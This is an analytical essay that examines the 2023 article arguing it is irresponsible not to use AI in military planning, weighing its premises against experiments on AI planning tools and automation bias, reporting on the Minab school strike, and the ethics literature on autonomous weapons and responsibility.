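# "The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military": the argument and how to judge it

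## What the paper argues

*The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (2023), by Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues, is a six-page article about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) in armed forces, published in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. The four authors think the debate has focused too much on weapons that pick and attack targets by themselves, and too little on software that helps officers plan. They argue that such software can make up for some limits of the human mind, and that ignoring this would be irresponsible and unethical. Tilburg University's record of the article lists six citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature.

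### Authors and setting

Roy Lindelauf is professor of data science at the Netherlands Defence Academy. He helped set up the Data Science Centre of Excellence at the Dutch Ministry of Defence and now leads it. According to The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, he flew Apache helicopters for the air force before he turned to mathematics. Herwin Meerveld, an air force lieutenant colonel, coordinates Lindelauf's centre and is working on a doctorate at Tilburg University about data science in strategic decision-making. The other two authors, E. O. Postma and M. Postma, were also at Tilburg. Lindelauf's centre listed Marie Postma, a professor of computational cognitive science, among the speakers at its first conference.

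Half the team belongs to an organisation that develops the kind of tool the article recommends. The Dutch Ministry of Defence, in *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027*, lists decision support and intelligence among its five priority areas for AI. The two officials know staff work first-hand and also have a stake in automating it, which matters when judging any premise that depends on how badly human planners perform. A 2025 opinion piece in the Dutch newspaper Volkskrant, *Als we wetenschap in dienst stellen van defensie*, objects to ties between universities and the defence ministry in general, arguing that they infringe academic freedom.

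The article went online on 14 February 2023, the day before the Dutch government opened the first global summit on responsible military AI, held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February (Government of the Netherlands, *Wrap up video REAIM Conference 15-16 february 2023*, 2023). About 2,000 delegates came, and Lindelauf was responsible for one of the workshops. Kajsa Ollongren, the defence minister, made much the same case there as the article does. She said in a statement from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) that, with the right frameworks and legislation, AI would allow faster and better-informed decisions, which would protect Dutch troops and limit casualties. Elke Schwarz, a critic of military AI who attended, told Computer Weekly that government delegates were very excited about the technology, if a little nervous, and that only one of them, from the Philippines, spoke about what AI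 could do for peace. Her remarks were about the summit and military AI in general and did not name the article.

### Planning, intelligence and the decision loop

The argument depends on distinguishing decision support systems from autonomous weapons. A *decision support system* is software that analyses, predicts or recommends while a human formally decides. An *autonomous weapon* selects and engages targets without further human input once someone has activated it. The authors abbreviate lethal autonomous weapon systems as LAWS.

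Decision support can still come close to the use of force. In a fictional scenario that Lindelauf described for the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2022), an algorithm uses 770 variables about an unstable country to derive rules about when an armed group is likely to attack a port. Another program scores a network of 70,000 people and businesses around that port and produces a list of a hundred suspects. Special forces arrest people on the list and find explosives. People make the decisions in this scenario, but the software largely determines whom they consider. Lindelauf added that he and his colleagues were still grappling with whether anyone could simply use such capabilities "without any caveats".

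The article's main subject is the *military decision-making process*, the US Army's method for turning a mission into orders. The article takes the seven steps of this process from the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders. On receipt of a mission, the commander alerts the staff, works out how much time is available and gives initial guidance. In mission analysis, the staff studies its orders, the enemy, the terrain and its own resources until it can state the problem. The staff then develops several *courses of action* (candidate plans), analyses each one, partly by wargaming, and compares them. The commander approves one, and the staff writes the orders, sends them out and hands the plan over for execution. Most of these steps contain many smaller ones, and the handbook lists eighteen for mission analysis alone. The US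 Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) calls the process the primary planning process of American divisions and reports that division staffs struggle to man their planning cells.

Planning draws on a separate process, the intelligence cycle, which in NATO's *AJP-2*, a doctrine publication on intelligence, has four stages:

- *Direction* settles what the commander needs to know and who should find it out.
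- *Collection* is the gathering of information from sources.
- *Processing* turns that information into intelligence by collating, evaluating and interpreting it.
- *Dissemination* brings the result to the people who need it.

In practice, many such cycles run at once, at different speeds. The authors also treat the targeting cycle, in which staff select targets and match weapons to them, as a sub-process of planning.

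Meerveld and colleagues value speed because of a third idea, the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which comes from the American strategist John Boyd. Each side in a fight observes what is happening, makes sense of it, chooses and acts, then starts again because the situation has changed. A side that completes the loop faster leaves its opponent responding to circumstances that no longer hold. They describe outpacing the opponent's loop as the aim of efficient planning.

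### The diagram

"The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military" presents the debate as a square with four quadrants, for human strengths, human weaknesses, machine strengths and machine weaknesses. The points in each quadrant are spread across the article and are roughly as follows.

| | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Highly complex tasks | Speed, pattern-finding in large datasets, scalable simulation, expandable memory |
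| Weaknesses | Cognitive bias, limited capacity to process data, slowness | Bias from built-in assumptions and from past data |

Red dashed lines in the diagram mark what the authors see as the focus of the current literature, which is the machine-weakness quadrant and the moment of attack at the very end of the planning process. Blue dashed lines mark the scope they would prefer, which covers all four quadrants and every step leading up to an attack.

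The paper supports its claim that the debate is stuck on lethal autonomous weapons with a 2022 literature review by its own authors Meerveld and Lindelauf, who found that most studies came from the social sciences and that few looked at data science at the operational and strategic levels. Others share the impression. French, in *War and Technology*, also observes that conversations about military AI centre more often than not on these weapons, and Schraagen (2024) stresses that many military applications have nothing to do with weapons.

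But widening the debate beyond autonomous weapons also gives critics more machine weaknesses to worry about. *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use* treats target recommendations separately from autonomous weapons and finds several ethical problems with the recommendations alone. One is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

### The argument, step by step

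Meerveld and colleagues do not number their premises. Laid out in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Military planning relies on labour-intensive, handmade products, which makes it slow and prone to cognitive bias.
2. Growing volumes of data, and pressure of time, make both problems worse.
3. AI can make planning faster and improve the quality of decisions.
4. Armed forces can manage the risks of AI if humans stay in control of it.
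5. Leaving human limits uncorrected may expose soldiers and civilians to greater risk.
6. Therefore, ignoring AI's capacity to correct them would be irresponsible and unethical.

The authors support the first premise by describing two biases. *Groupthink*, in which members of a group settle on a shared view and stop testing it, is a danger when intelligence staffs analyse and assess information. *Anchoring* is giving too much weight to the evidence that comes first. In the authors' example, aviators planning a helicopter mission must find the best battle positions, but they have already received a list of good ones. The list becomes the anchor, and the group may never properly consider the rest of the terrain. The scene is plausible, and Lindelauf presumably knows it from flying experience, but it is only an illustration. The authors offer no figures on how often planners make this mistake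 or how serious the consequences are.

American trainers do report that planning goes wrong, but they explain it differently. The Center for Army Lessons Learned describes units that can no longer plan in detail and that skip steps when time is short, which often makes the mission go worse. It blames a lack of planning expertise, and its handbook is meant to restore some. So even if the first premise is true, software may not be the right remedy. The Netherlands Defence Academy itself is studying how army units deal with bias when they must decide quickly, in a doctoral project announced by VU Amsterdam (2026) in *Research into decision-making under time pressure*.

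The second premise is that human minds are poorly equipped to turn the modern flood of data into knowledge. Staffs now have to combine numbers, text, sound and images, much of it from open sources. NATO also warns that information overload can end in "decision paralysis", but it is less hopeful about technology, which it says does not necessarily improve anyone's understanding of the information and can leave a headquarters dependent on a single point of failure. The appeal to time pressure is also circular, because if both sides buy tools that speed up their decisions, each has less time than before. The authors count speed as a gain and do not discuss an opponent who has the same software.

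The third premise contains two claims, one about speed and one about quality, and a tool could satisfy either without the other. The supporting examples range from terrain analysis and wargaming to programs that summarise text. Some are part of the targeting process itself, such as software for choosing a weapon or estimating collateral damage, so "decision support" in this article covers much more than paperwork.

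Support for the fourth premise is thin. The authors say commanders should know how a system works, what it bases its outputs on, which tasks suit automation and how to handle technical errors. They call this "a part of the solution" but do not say what the other parts are. They also want AI to remain under *meaningful human control*, which in this debate usually means that people have enough understanding, time and authority to govern what a system does. They put the word "meaningful" in brackets and never define it. This gap matters because a staff that adopts AI to decide faster may have less time to check it.

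As for the fifth premise, the authors hardly argue for it at all. It surfaces in the last sentence of the article.

### What the authors concede

The authors do not argue for autonomous weapons. They write that such weapons are generally considered illegal and immoral, even though they might reduce the danger to military personnel, and that policymakers agree AI cannot fully replace human decisions. They allow that certain military robots under human control may be permissible for self-defence. *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use* surveys arguments on both sides, so the matter is less settled than the first claim suggests. That claim also creates a problem for their own argument, because if a weapon can lower the risk to soldiers and still be immoral, then lower risk is not enough to make a technology permissible, let alone obligatory. The authors could reply that autonomous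 weapons do more harm overall once the effects on civilians and the risk of escalation are included, but they do not say so.

The authors also grant that humans outperform machines at highly complex tasks, which are therefore unsuitable for automation. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that planners are so vulnerable to bias because the information they face is so complex. Perhaps "complex" means difficult to judge in the first case and involving a mass of data in the second. But much of military planning involves both, and the authors do not say where they would draw the line.

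The last concession is that machine learning has biases of its own. One is unavoidable, because any system that learns from examples needs assumptions, called its *inductive bias*, to handle cases it has not seen. The other comes from the data, which often record past human decisions. Meerveld and colleagues see an opportunity here, since uncovering such a bias may reveal something about how people performed in the past. Until then, though, the tool may repeat the fault it was supposed to correct. For example, software trained on the battle positions that earlier aviators chose could anchor their successors to the same positions.

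### The narrow claim and the title

The authors align themselves with a consequentialist approach, which judges actions by their outcomes, and conclude that military effectiveness belongs in any discussion of responsible AI. Such an argument needs some estimate of how much harm follows with AI and how much without it, but the article gives none. The authors rely on existing literature and on examples of what AI might do, and they report no experiment or comparison of planning staffs. Nearly all of their text concerns whether AI could help planners. They draw the moral conclusion in one closing sentence, where they call it irresponsible and unethical to ignore AI's ability to relieve human cognitive limits, "thereby potentially increasing risks for military personnel and civilians".

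The word "potentially" limits the claim to saying that forgoing AI might increase the risk to soldiers and civilians. A claim that it does increase the risk would need evidence. But a bad tool, or a good one used by a hurried staff, might also increase that risk, so the possibility of harm can support a duty to find out which choice is irresponsible, but cannot show which one is.

The closing sentence also makes a narrower claim than the title, because it condemns *ignoring* what AI can do rather than *not using* it. An air force that tests a planning tool and shelves it because its crews plan no better with it would be irresponsible by the title's standard but not by the closing sentence's. The paper does not keep strictly to the narrower claim, since its conclusion also calls the use of AI across the whole decision-making chain "feasible and necessary". A reader can accept the narrow claim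 if there is a credible prospect of benefit. The broad one requires showing that particular tools reduce harm on balance when real staffs use them, and that no moral objection outweighs the gain.

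## Checking whether AI makes military decisions better and faster

### The tools in the article

Meerveld and colleagues back their claim that AI makes military decisions better and faster with about a dozen examples of AI tools. They do not sort the examples by maturity, but their wording and references give a rough idea of how mature the tools are.

| Tool | What it does | Apparent status in 2023 |
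|---|---|---|
| Choosing weapons and estimating collateral damage | Matches a weapon to a target and estimates the harm to people and property nearby | In use |
| Predicting engine failures | Warns maintenance crews before an aircraft engine breaks down | Demonstrated in a military setting |
| Terrain analysis | Helps analysts produce map products that show good positions and routes | Research or prototype |
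| Monitoring attention | Uses sensors and brain data to detect a wandering or overloaded mind | Research or prototype |
| Target system analysis | Recognises objects in satellite images and predicts where enemy troops are, in a process that normally takes months | Partly available, partly proposed |
| Wargaming | Helps players understand how an adversary sees the situation | Proposal |
| Live monitoring of all relevant bases and infrastructure | Keeps a current digital copy of each site | Something that "might be possible" |

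"The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military" also suggests borrowing software that routes ships around bad weather or picks sports teams. The only planning tools it describes as already in use are for targeting, where mistakes are most likely to kill someone.

### The study behind the claim about bias

The article's one specific claim about quality is that automated analysis of competing hypotheses can avoid confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). An analyst who uses this technique draws a table of hypotheses and evidence, marks the evidence that is inconsistent with each hypothesis, and picks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The article cites *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), but that study tested people using the technique with pen and paper, and its results were mixed.

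Dhami and her co-authors recruited 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation and randomly chose half for a half-day course in the technique. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man came from. They knew how common each tribe was and had twelve pieces of evidence with probabilities attached, so the problem had a correct answer.

Nine of the 25 trained analysts found the correct answer, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave one, so the training made no detectable difference to accuracy. Twenty trained analysts paid attention to which evidence distinguished the tribes, compared with 8 untrained analysts. But only 3 trained analysts took account of how common each tribe was, compared with 13 untrained analysts, and 9 trained analysts reached conclusions that did not match their own tables. The untrained analysts were less biased than the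 technique's supporters assume, since all of them identified all four hypotheses and most weighed evidence on both sides.

A program that followed the technique faithfully would always leave out how common each possibility is to begin with, because the technique gives no guidance on that. A defender of the citation could still say that software would at least apply the technique consistently. Dhami and colleagues suggest that decision-support tools might help with this, and they found that the more consistent analysts were more often right, though very few analysts scored their evidence consistently.

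### Plans written by software

Better evidence comes from three experiments the US Air Force ran in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force said that in the first experiment, AI made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

In the second, the task was to match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that not all of the machine plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025)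 says the software was about as accurate as people and mentions one tool whose recommendations were 70% valid. Both accounts can be correct if some of the human plans were also flawed.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Checking one company's output at ten seconds per solution would take almost 17 hours. In practice a staff would look at only the top few, so the software's ranking would determine which solutions they considered.

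The third experiment gave the most striking result. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article, that AI systems generated courses of action in under a minute and that 97% of those from the best tool were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their courses of action were viable. Meerveld and colleagues described human planning as slow and unreliable but lacked figures like these to support the claim.

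Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and set them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97% tool had cleaned up all the data and reworked the written briefing so that its software could process them. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

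The 97% is also the best tool's score, while the 48% describes people in general. Henley does not say how many plans either percentage is based on or who judged them. The experiment makes it credible that software can beat tired people at unfamiliar problems when someone has prepared the data well. It is weaker evidence about an experienced staff doing its usual work, and it does not show how well such a staff would do using the tool.

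### Whether people follow the advice

The benefit of good AI recommendations, and most of the danger of bad ones, depends on whether officers follow them. Two recent experiments measured whether future officers do.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol by remote control and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip a stranger appeared, carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a camera or phone. The trainee could click a mouse to shoot or hold fire, and the rules allowed shooting only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those that object-recognition software produces, some correct and some wrong, and the other clips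 had none.

The labels, whether right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to how often trainees decided correctly. The object the stranger was holding mattered much more. In one series of clips, trainees were considerably less likely to decide correctly when he had a camera than when he had a rifle, meaning they shot people they should have spared. Correct labels did not detectably reduce those mistakes, so the experiment doesn't support the hope that AI will protect civilians in this way.

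This result may not generalise. The experimenters had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Finally, the trainees could see the stranger for themselves, whereas a planner who receives a list of suspects drawn from thousands of records cannot see the people on it and may depend far more on the software.

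*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all university-educated and aged 25 or under. Participants looked briefly at an aircraft and decided from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers counted switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias, and failing to follow correct AI advice as *algorithm aversion*, or undue distrust of a machine.

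| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Automation bias | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The bias figures look low partly because they are shares of all these rounds, including those with correct advice. In the researchers' statistical model, a cadet had an 8.3% chance of following wrong advice, and a member of the public had an 18.2% chance. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had been well tested.

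The aversion figures are probably too high. The 516 rounds are almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their measure whether cadets distrusted the system or were confident in their first answer.

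The results are encouraging about training but do not prove that it made the difference. The cadets were already better at the task in practice rounds and knew more about AI, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores and AI background. They also cite an earlier finding that is a harder problem for optimists. People make more automation bias errors when a tool is consistently very accurate, so users may become worse at catching a tool's remaining mistakes as it improves.

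Distrust of automated systems can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

### Faster decisions and the number of mistakes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a staff approves 10 targets a day and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 0.5 wrong strikes a day. With AI, the same staff approves 100 targets a day and gets 2% wrong, which makes 2 wrong strikes a day. The error rate has fallen, but the number of wrong strikes has quadrupled. The error rate would have to fall to 0.5% to keep wrong strikes at 0.5 a day.

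One objection is that a daily count is the wrong measure, because total harm also depends on what the extra strikes achieve and how long the war lasts. If the war ends once the staff has struck 1,000 targets, the slow staff needs 100 days and makes 50 wrong strikes, while the fast one needs 10 days and makes 20, so speed saves lives. But this assumes that the number of targets is fixed. If the fast staff keeps finding 100 new targets a day and the war still takes 100 days, it makes 200 wrong strikes. The argument for speed therefore depends heavily on whether faster targeting ends wars sooner or just produces more targets.

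One risk is that automation lengthens target lists, as it reportedly did in Israel's campaign in Gaza. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) cites anonymous sources who told +972 Magazine that automation had raised the Israeli targeting division's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day.

Amoroso and his co-authors call time pressure *inherent* when the situation imposes it. A nuclear missile, for example, typically arrives in less than 30 minutes, however anyone organises the response. They call it *induced* when the people running a system create it, for instance by expecting human reviewers to keep up with a machine. The sources in Gaza said they were judged by how many targets they generated, and one reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. But Kahn and colleagues think the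 reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

Under inherent pressure, a faster AI tool might give people more time to think. But Amoroso and colleagues doubt that it would help with nuclear warnings, because an error would be so catastrophic that officials would have to spend the time saved on checking the output. Under induced pressure, commanders have created the time shortage themselves and can relieve it by asking for fewer targets. The race for speed between two armies falls somewhere between these two cases.

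Time pressure also makes automation bias more likely. Amoroso and colleagues argue that a machine's recommendation works as an anchor, keeping the reviewer's own judgement close to it. Anchoring is one of the human weaknesses Meerveld and colleagues hoped AI would help correct. Officers also have a career incentive to accept the system's advice, because they can blame the software if the advice is bad but are personally blamed if they override it and are wrong.

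### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Michigan Public (2026) reported that at least 165 civilians died, many of them children, and that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Other counts range from about 150 to 175.

The US military was selecting targets very quickly, mainly with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images with other intelligence. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, a 20-person American unit using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. The system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

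The best-supported explanation for the strike is outdated intelligence. The school had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but satellite images show that a wall separated it by 2016. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list, and Reuters (2026) cited sources who pointed to outdated targeting data. An American analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Three sources later told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

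AI's role is less clear. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. That month, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people, and noted that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American coverage, adds that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

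These findings come from officials describing an unpublished review. In mid-October the Pentagon was still withholding it until after the November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The public reporting does not establish whether Maven suggested the school as a target or the site was already on an older list. It also does not establish that a slower staff would have caught the mistake. People working without AI can also bomb a building because their records are out of date.

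If the September reports are right, though, Maven could have contributed to the disaster without making a wrong recommendation. Staff may have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the data were sound. Psychologists call this an error of omission, and the West Point experiment could not test for it because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice. The case also gives some support to Meerveld and colleagues, since software that compared the two databases might have found the analyst's note in time, although some staff apparently believed they already had software that would catch such things.

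## Checking whether a benefit creates a duty

### Four conditions

Suppose that a planning tool really does help staffs make better decisions. An armed force that declines it may still be acting responsibly, because it is one thing to show that a tool would help and another to show that doing without it is wrong. The stronger claim needs at least four conditions:

- *Someone has shown the benefit.* The evidence should come from the kind of staff and the kind of work the tool is meant for.
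- *No safer alternative does as well.* In the Minab case, an ordinary link between the two databases, or enough staff to recheck old targets, might have helped as much as AI.
- *No separate moral limit rules the tool out.* Executing a few prisoners might frighten an enemy into surrendering and so save lives overall, but it would still be wrong.
- *The benefit lasts once adversaries have the tool too.* A lead in speed disappears if the other side becomes equally fast.

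Meerveld and colleagues spend most of their article on possible benefits. They touch on moral limits when they set autonomous weapons aside, but they do not compare AI with other remedies.

A more recent argument has the same weakness. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) writes that a commander who refuses AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may have "dirty hands", a share of guilt that good intentions do not remove. Filler's example is a commander who prefers a slower human process to a more precise but "less proven" AI option, and so accepts "foreseeable and avoidable harm". But if the AI option is less proven, it is hard to see how the commander could have foreseen that it would prevent the harm. Filler also says that a simple, predictable system may be ethically better than an advanced one that nobody understands, which seems sounder advice.

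In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller is much more favourable to autonomous weapons than most writers on the subject, yet he argues that a state may use one in a particular combat situation only if it can show that the weapon would comply with the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks such weapons may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. Applied to planning software, the standard would require a defence ministry to produce the evidence before buying, whereas Meerveld and colleagues' closing sentence puts the pressure on whoever hesitates.

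### Two earlier arguments for a duty

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He gave six reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It may have better sensors than a person, and it has no fear or anger. It can avoid *scenario fulfilment*, in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. It can combine more sources of information, faster. It can also monitor the conduct of everyone on the battlefield and report violations. The points about scenario fulfilment and combining sources apply well to planning, but the one about self-protection does not, since officers in a headquarters seldom fire to save their own lives.

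Unlike Meerveld and colleagues, Arkin had data on human failings. In a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by kicking them or needlessly destroying property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought that troops owed noncombatants dignity and respect. But these figures describe troops in a combat zone, many of them angry or recently bereaved, and Arkin had no comparable figures for robots. He listed basic problems that researchers had yet to solve, including how a machine could tell combatants from noncombatants.

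Accounts also conflict about one of Arkin's examples, the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an airliner. He attributes it partly to scenario fulfilment in the crew. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, blame automation bias. They write that the ship's system misidentified the airliner as a fighter and that nobody in a command crew of eighteen disagreed. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew overrode a correct identification. The last two accounts cannot both be right, so the case is poor evidence for any general view about trusting machines.

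Arkin's moral conclusion is conditional. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he wrote that if robots can come to outperform people, "there may even exist a moral imperative" to use them. He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and even after that he would use it only in narrow situations alongside human soldiers. So Arkin, a leading advocate of robots that kill, claimed less for them than the title of the 2023 article claims for AI in general.

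Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued in 2010 for a duty to use uninhabited aircraft. He based it on the *principle of unnecessary risk*, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. Under this principle, a person who orders another to pursue a good goal must, other things being equal, choose means that do not violate justice or make the world worse. Those means must also not expose the other person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Because drones keep pilots out of danger, the principle requires commanders to use one when the mission is justified and the drone can carry it out as justly as a crewed aircraft.

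This principle contains much of what the 2023 article leaves out, including a limit set by justice and a comparison with other means. But a drone reduces the danger to its pilot because the pilot is somewhere else, while planning software reduces the danger to soldiers only if it leads to better plans. Strawser's reasoning therefore cannot support a duty to use the software without evidence that it improves plans.

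The benefit also depends on what drones are compared with. Olsthoorn notes that drones may kill fewer civilians than crewed aircraft would under the same circumstances, partly because they can fly lower and slower. But states also use drones where they would not send crewed aircraft, as in targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen, and in those cases the alternative may be no attack. Strawser responds to the worry that drones make war too easy by arguing that such predictions are too uncertain to justify exposing soldiers to needless risk now. This is a good answer for a commander who already has a justified mission, but it is less convincing for a ministry deciding what to buy, because the ministry can study whether similar tools led to more attacks.

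Strawser argues for a duty to protect soldiers, while Arkin argues for a duty to protect civilians. Meerveld and colleagues mention both groups in one phrase, but what protects one can endanger the other. According to Olsthoorn, about 500 civilians died in the 1999 Kosovo War and NATO lost nobody. The military ethicist Martin Cook observed that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. A planning tool designed to minimise friendly losses could also recommend shifting risk from soldiers to civilians, and a staff could truthfully report that the tool had made soldiers safer.

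### Who is responsible

Some critics think certain uses of machines are wrong even if they save lives. Robert Sparrow points out in *Robots and respect* that Arkin's test of whether machines do better than human beings relies on a controversial, essentially consequentialist view of morality. Meerveld and colleagues openly take a consequentialist approach, so they too need an answer for readers who don't share it.

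Sparrow's best-known objection, from 2007, concerns the *responsibility gap*, in which harm is done but nobody can fairly be held responsible because a machine shaped the decision. For example, an autonomous weapon might bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender, after its programmers warned that it could act unexpectedly. The officer who sent it could not control its choice, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow argues that fighting justly requires someone who can answer for each killing, so armies should not use such a weapon. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, call this the most important argument against killer robots but reject it. They think the crucial question is whether a technology redistributes risk fairly, and that some killer robots will do so.

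Miller (2025) replies that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they know to be unpredictable are responsible for the results, and that designers, manufacturers and operators share that responsibility. This reply deals well with recklessness but is less satisfying when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still selected the wrong target. However, an ordinary missile can also go astray without anyone being guilty.

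Filler goes further and blames any gap on the institution. A ship's captain loses her command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep at the time, because her job includes building a crew that acts responsibly without her. But a captain can question and train her crew. A commander who cannot find out why a system made a recommendation is in a weaker position, and blaming that commander isn't fair just because a regulation requires it.

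Nathan Wood argued in 2025 that limits set in advance can preserve control and responsibility. Miller's discussion suggests some possible limits for a weapon, which would not learn during the mission, would carry a small charge over a short distance, and would operate only where civilians have long since left. Such limits work only as well as the commander can predict what will fall within them. "Tanks in this valley tonight" is specific enough to be usable, but a limit like "probable militants" leaves the hardest judgement to the machine.

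### Systematic killing and moral skill

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz objected in 2023 to the idea that dispassionate killing is an improvement. Arkin hopes that machines without anger or fear will commit fewer atrocities, but some of the worst killing in history was calm and well organised. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons encourage people to devalue those they target and weaken the moral agency of those who kill. Arkin's own article gives them some support, because several of the twelve reasons it lists for killing civilians in war, such as strategic usefulness, profit and the removal of future fighters, involve calculation more than rage. A robot would have none of these motives, but a commander who had them could use it to kill civilians efficiently.

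Heller answers that Schwarz and Renic never explain why killing by machines would make war more violent. If machines' unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than soldiers' predictable ones, he sees no moral argument against using the machines. One explanation is that an organisation may kill more people when killing is easy, as the reported growth of Israel's target lists suggests. Heller can accept this, since anyone who judges by outcomes must count the extra deaths. But he would then have to compare whole campaigns as well as how soldiers and machines perform in one combat situation.

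Another version of the objection holds that treating a person as an item to be processed is wrong in itself, so casualty figures could not refute it. Sparrow concedes that the philosophical case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics sometimes claim, but he still thinks it is strong enough to support a ban.

Shannon Vallor follows Aristotle in holding that people acquire moral virtue through practice. She objects that soldiers who leave their decisions to machines will gradually lose it, which she calls *moral deskilling*. French and Lindsay apply the idea to decision support, arguing that an officer who has not made a hard decision for years may not notice when software's advice is gradually becoming unethical.

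Their remedy is to use AI as an *option generator*, which proposes courses of action and challenges assumptions while people make the decisions. They describe how the US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation from its requirements and later restored it, partly so that sailors could recognise when GPS was failing. Planning staffs could likewise practise regularly without their software. This would help, but thinking of options is a large part of planning, and officers who only choose from a machine's list would still get less practice at it. A sceptic might cite Arkin's survey to question how much moral skill soldiers have to lose, but the survey could equally be a reason to give them more practice.

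### When rivals adopt the same tools

In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz describes a panel at a 2024 AI exposition in Washington. The speakers suggested that responsible powers must acquire AI weapons to deter irresponsible powers, and that the responsible powers would of course use these weapons responsibly. The head of an AI targeting company said that the people in his industry were the real peace activists. Schwarz calls this reasoning muddled. She also argues that AI's emphasis on speed is incompatible with ethical deliberation, and that a system that identifies a person as a target has already turned that person into an object.

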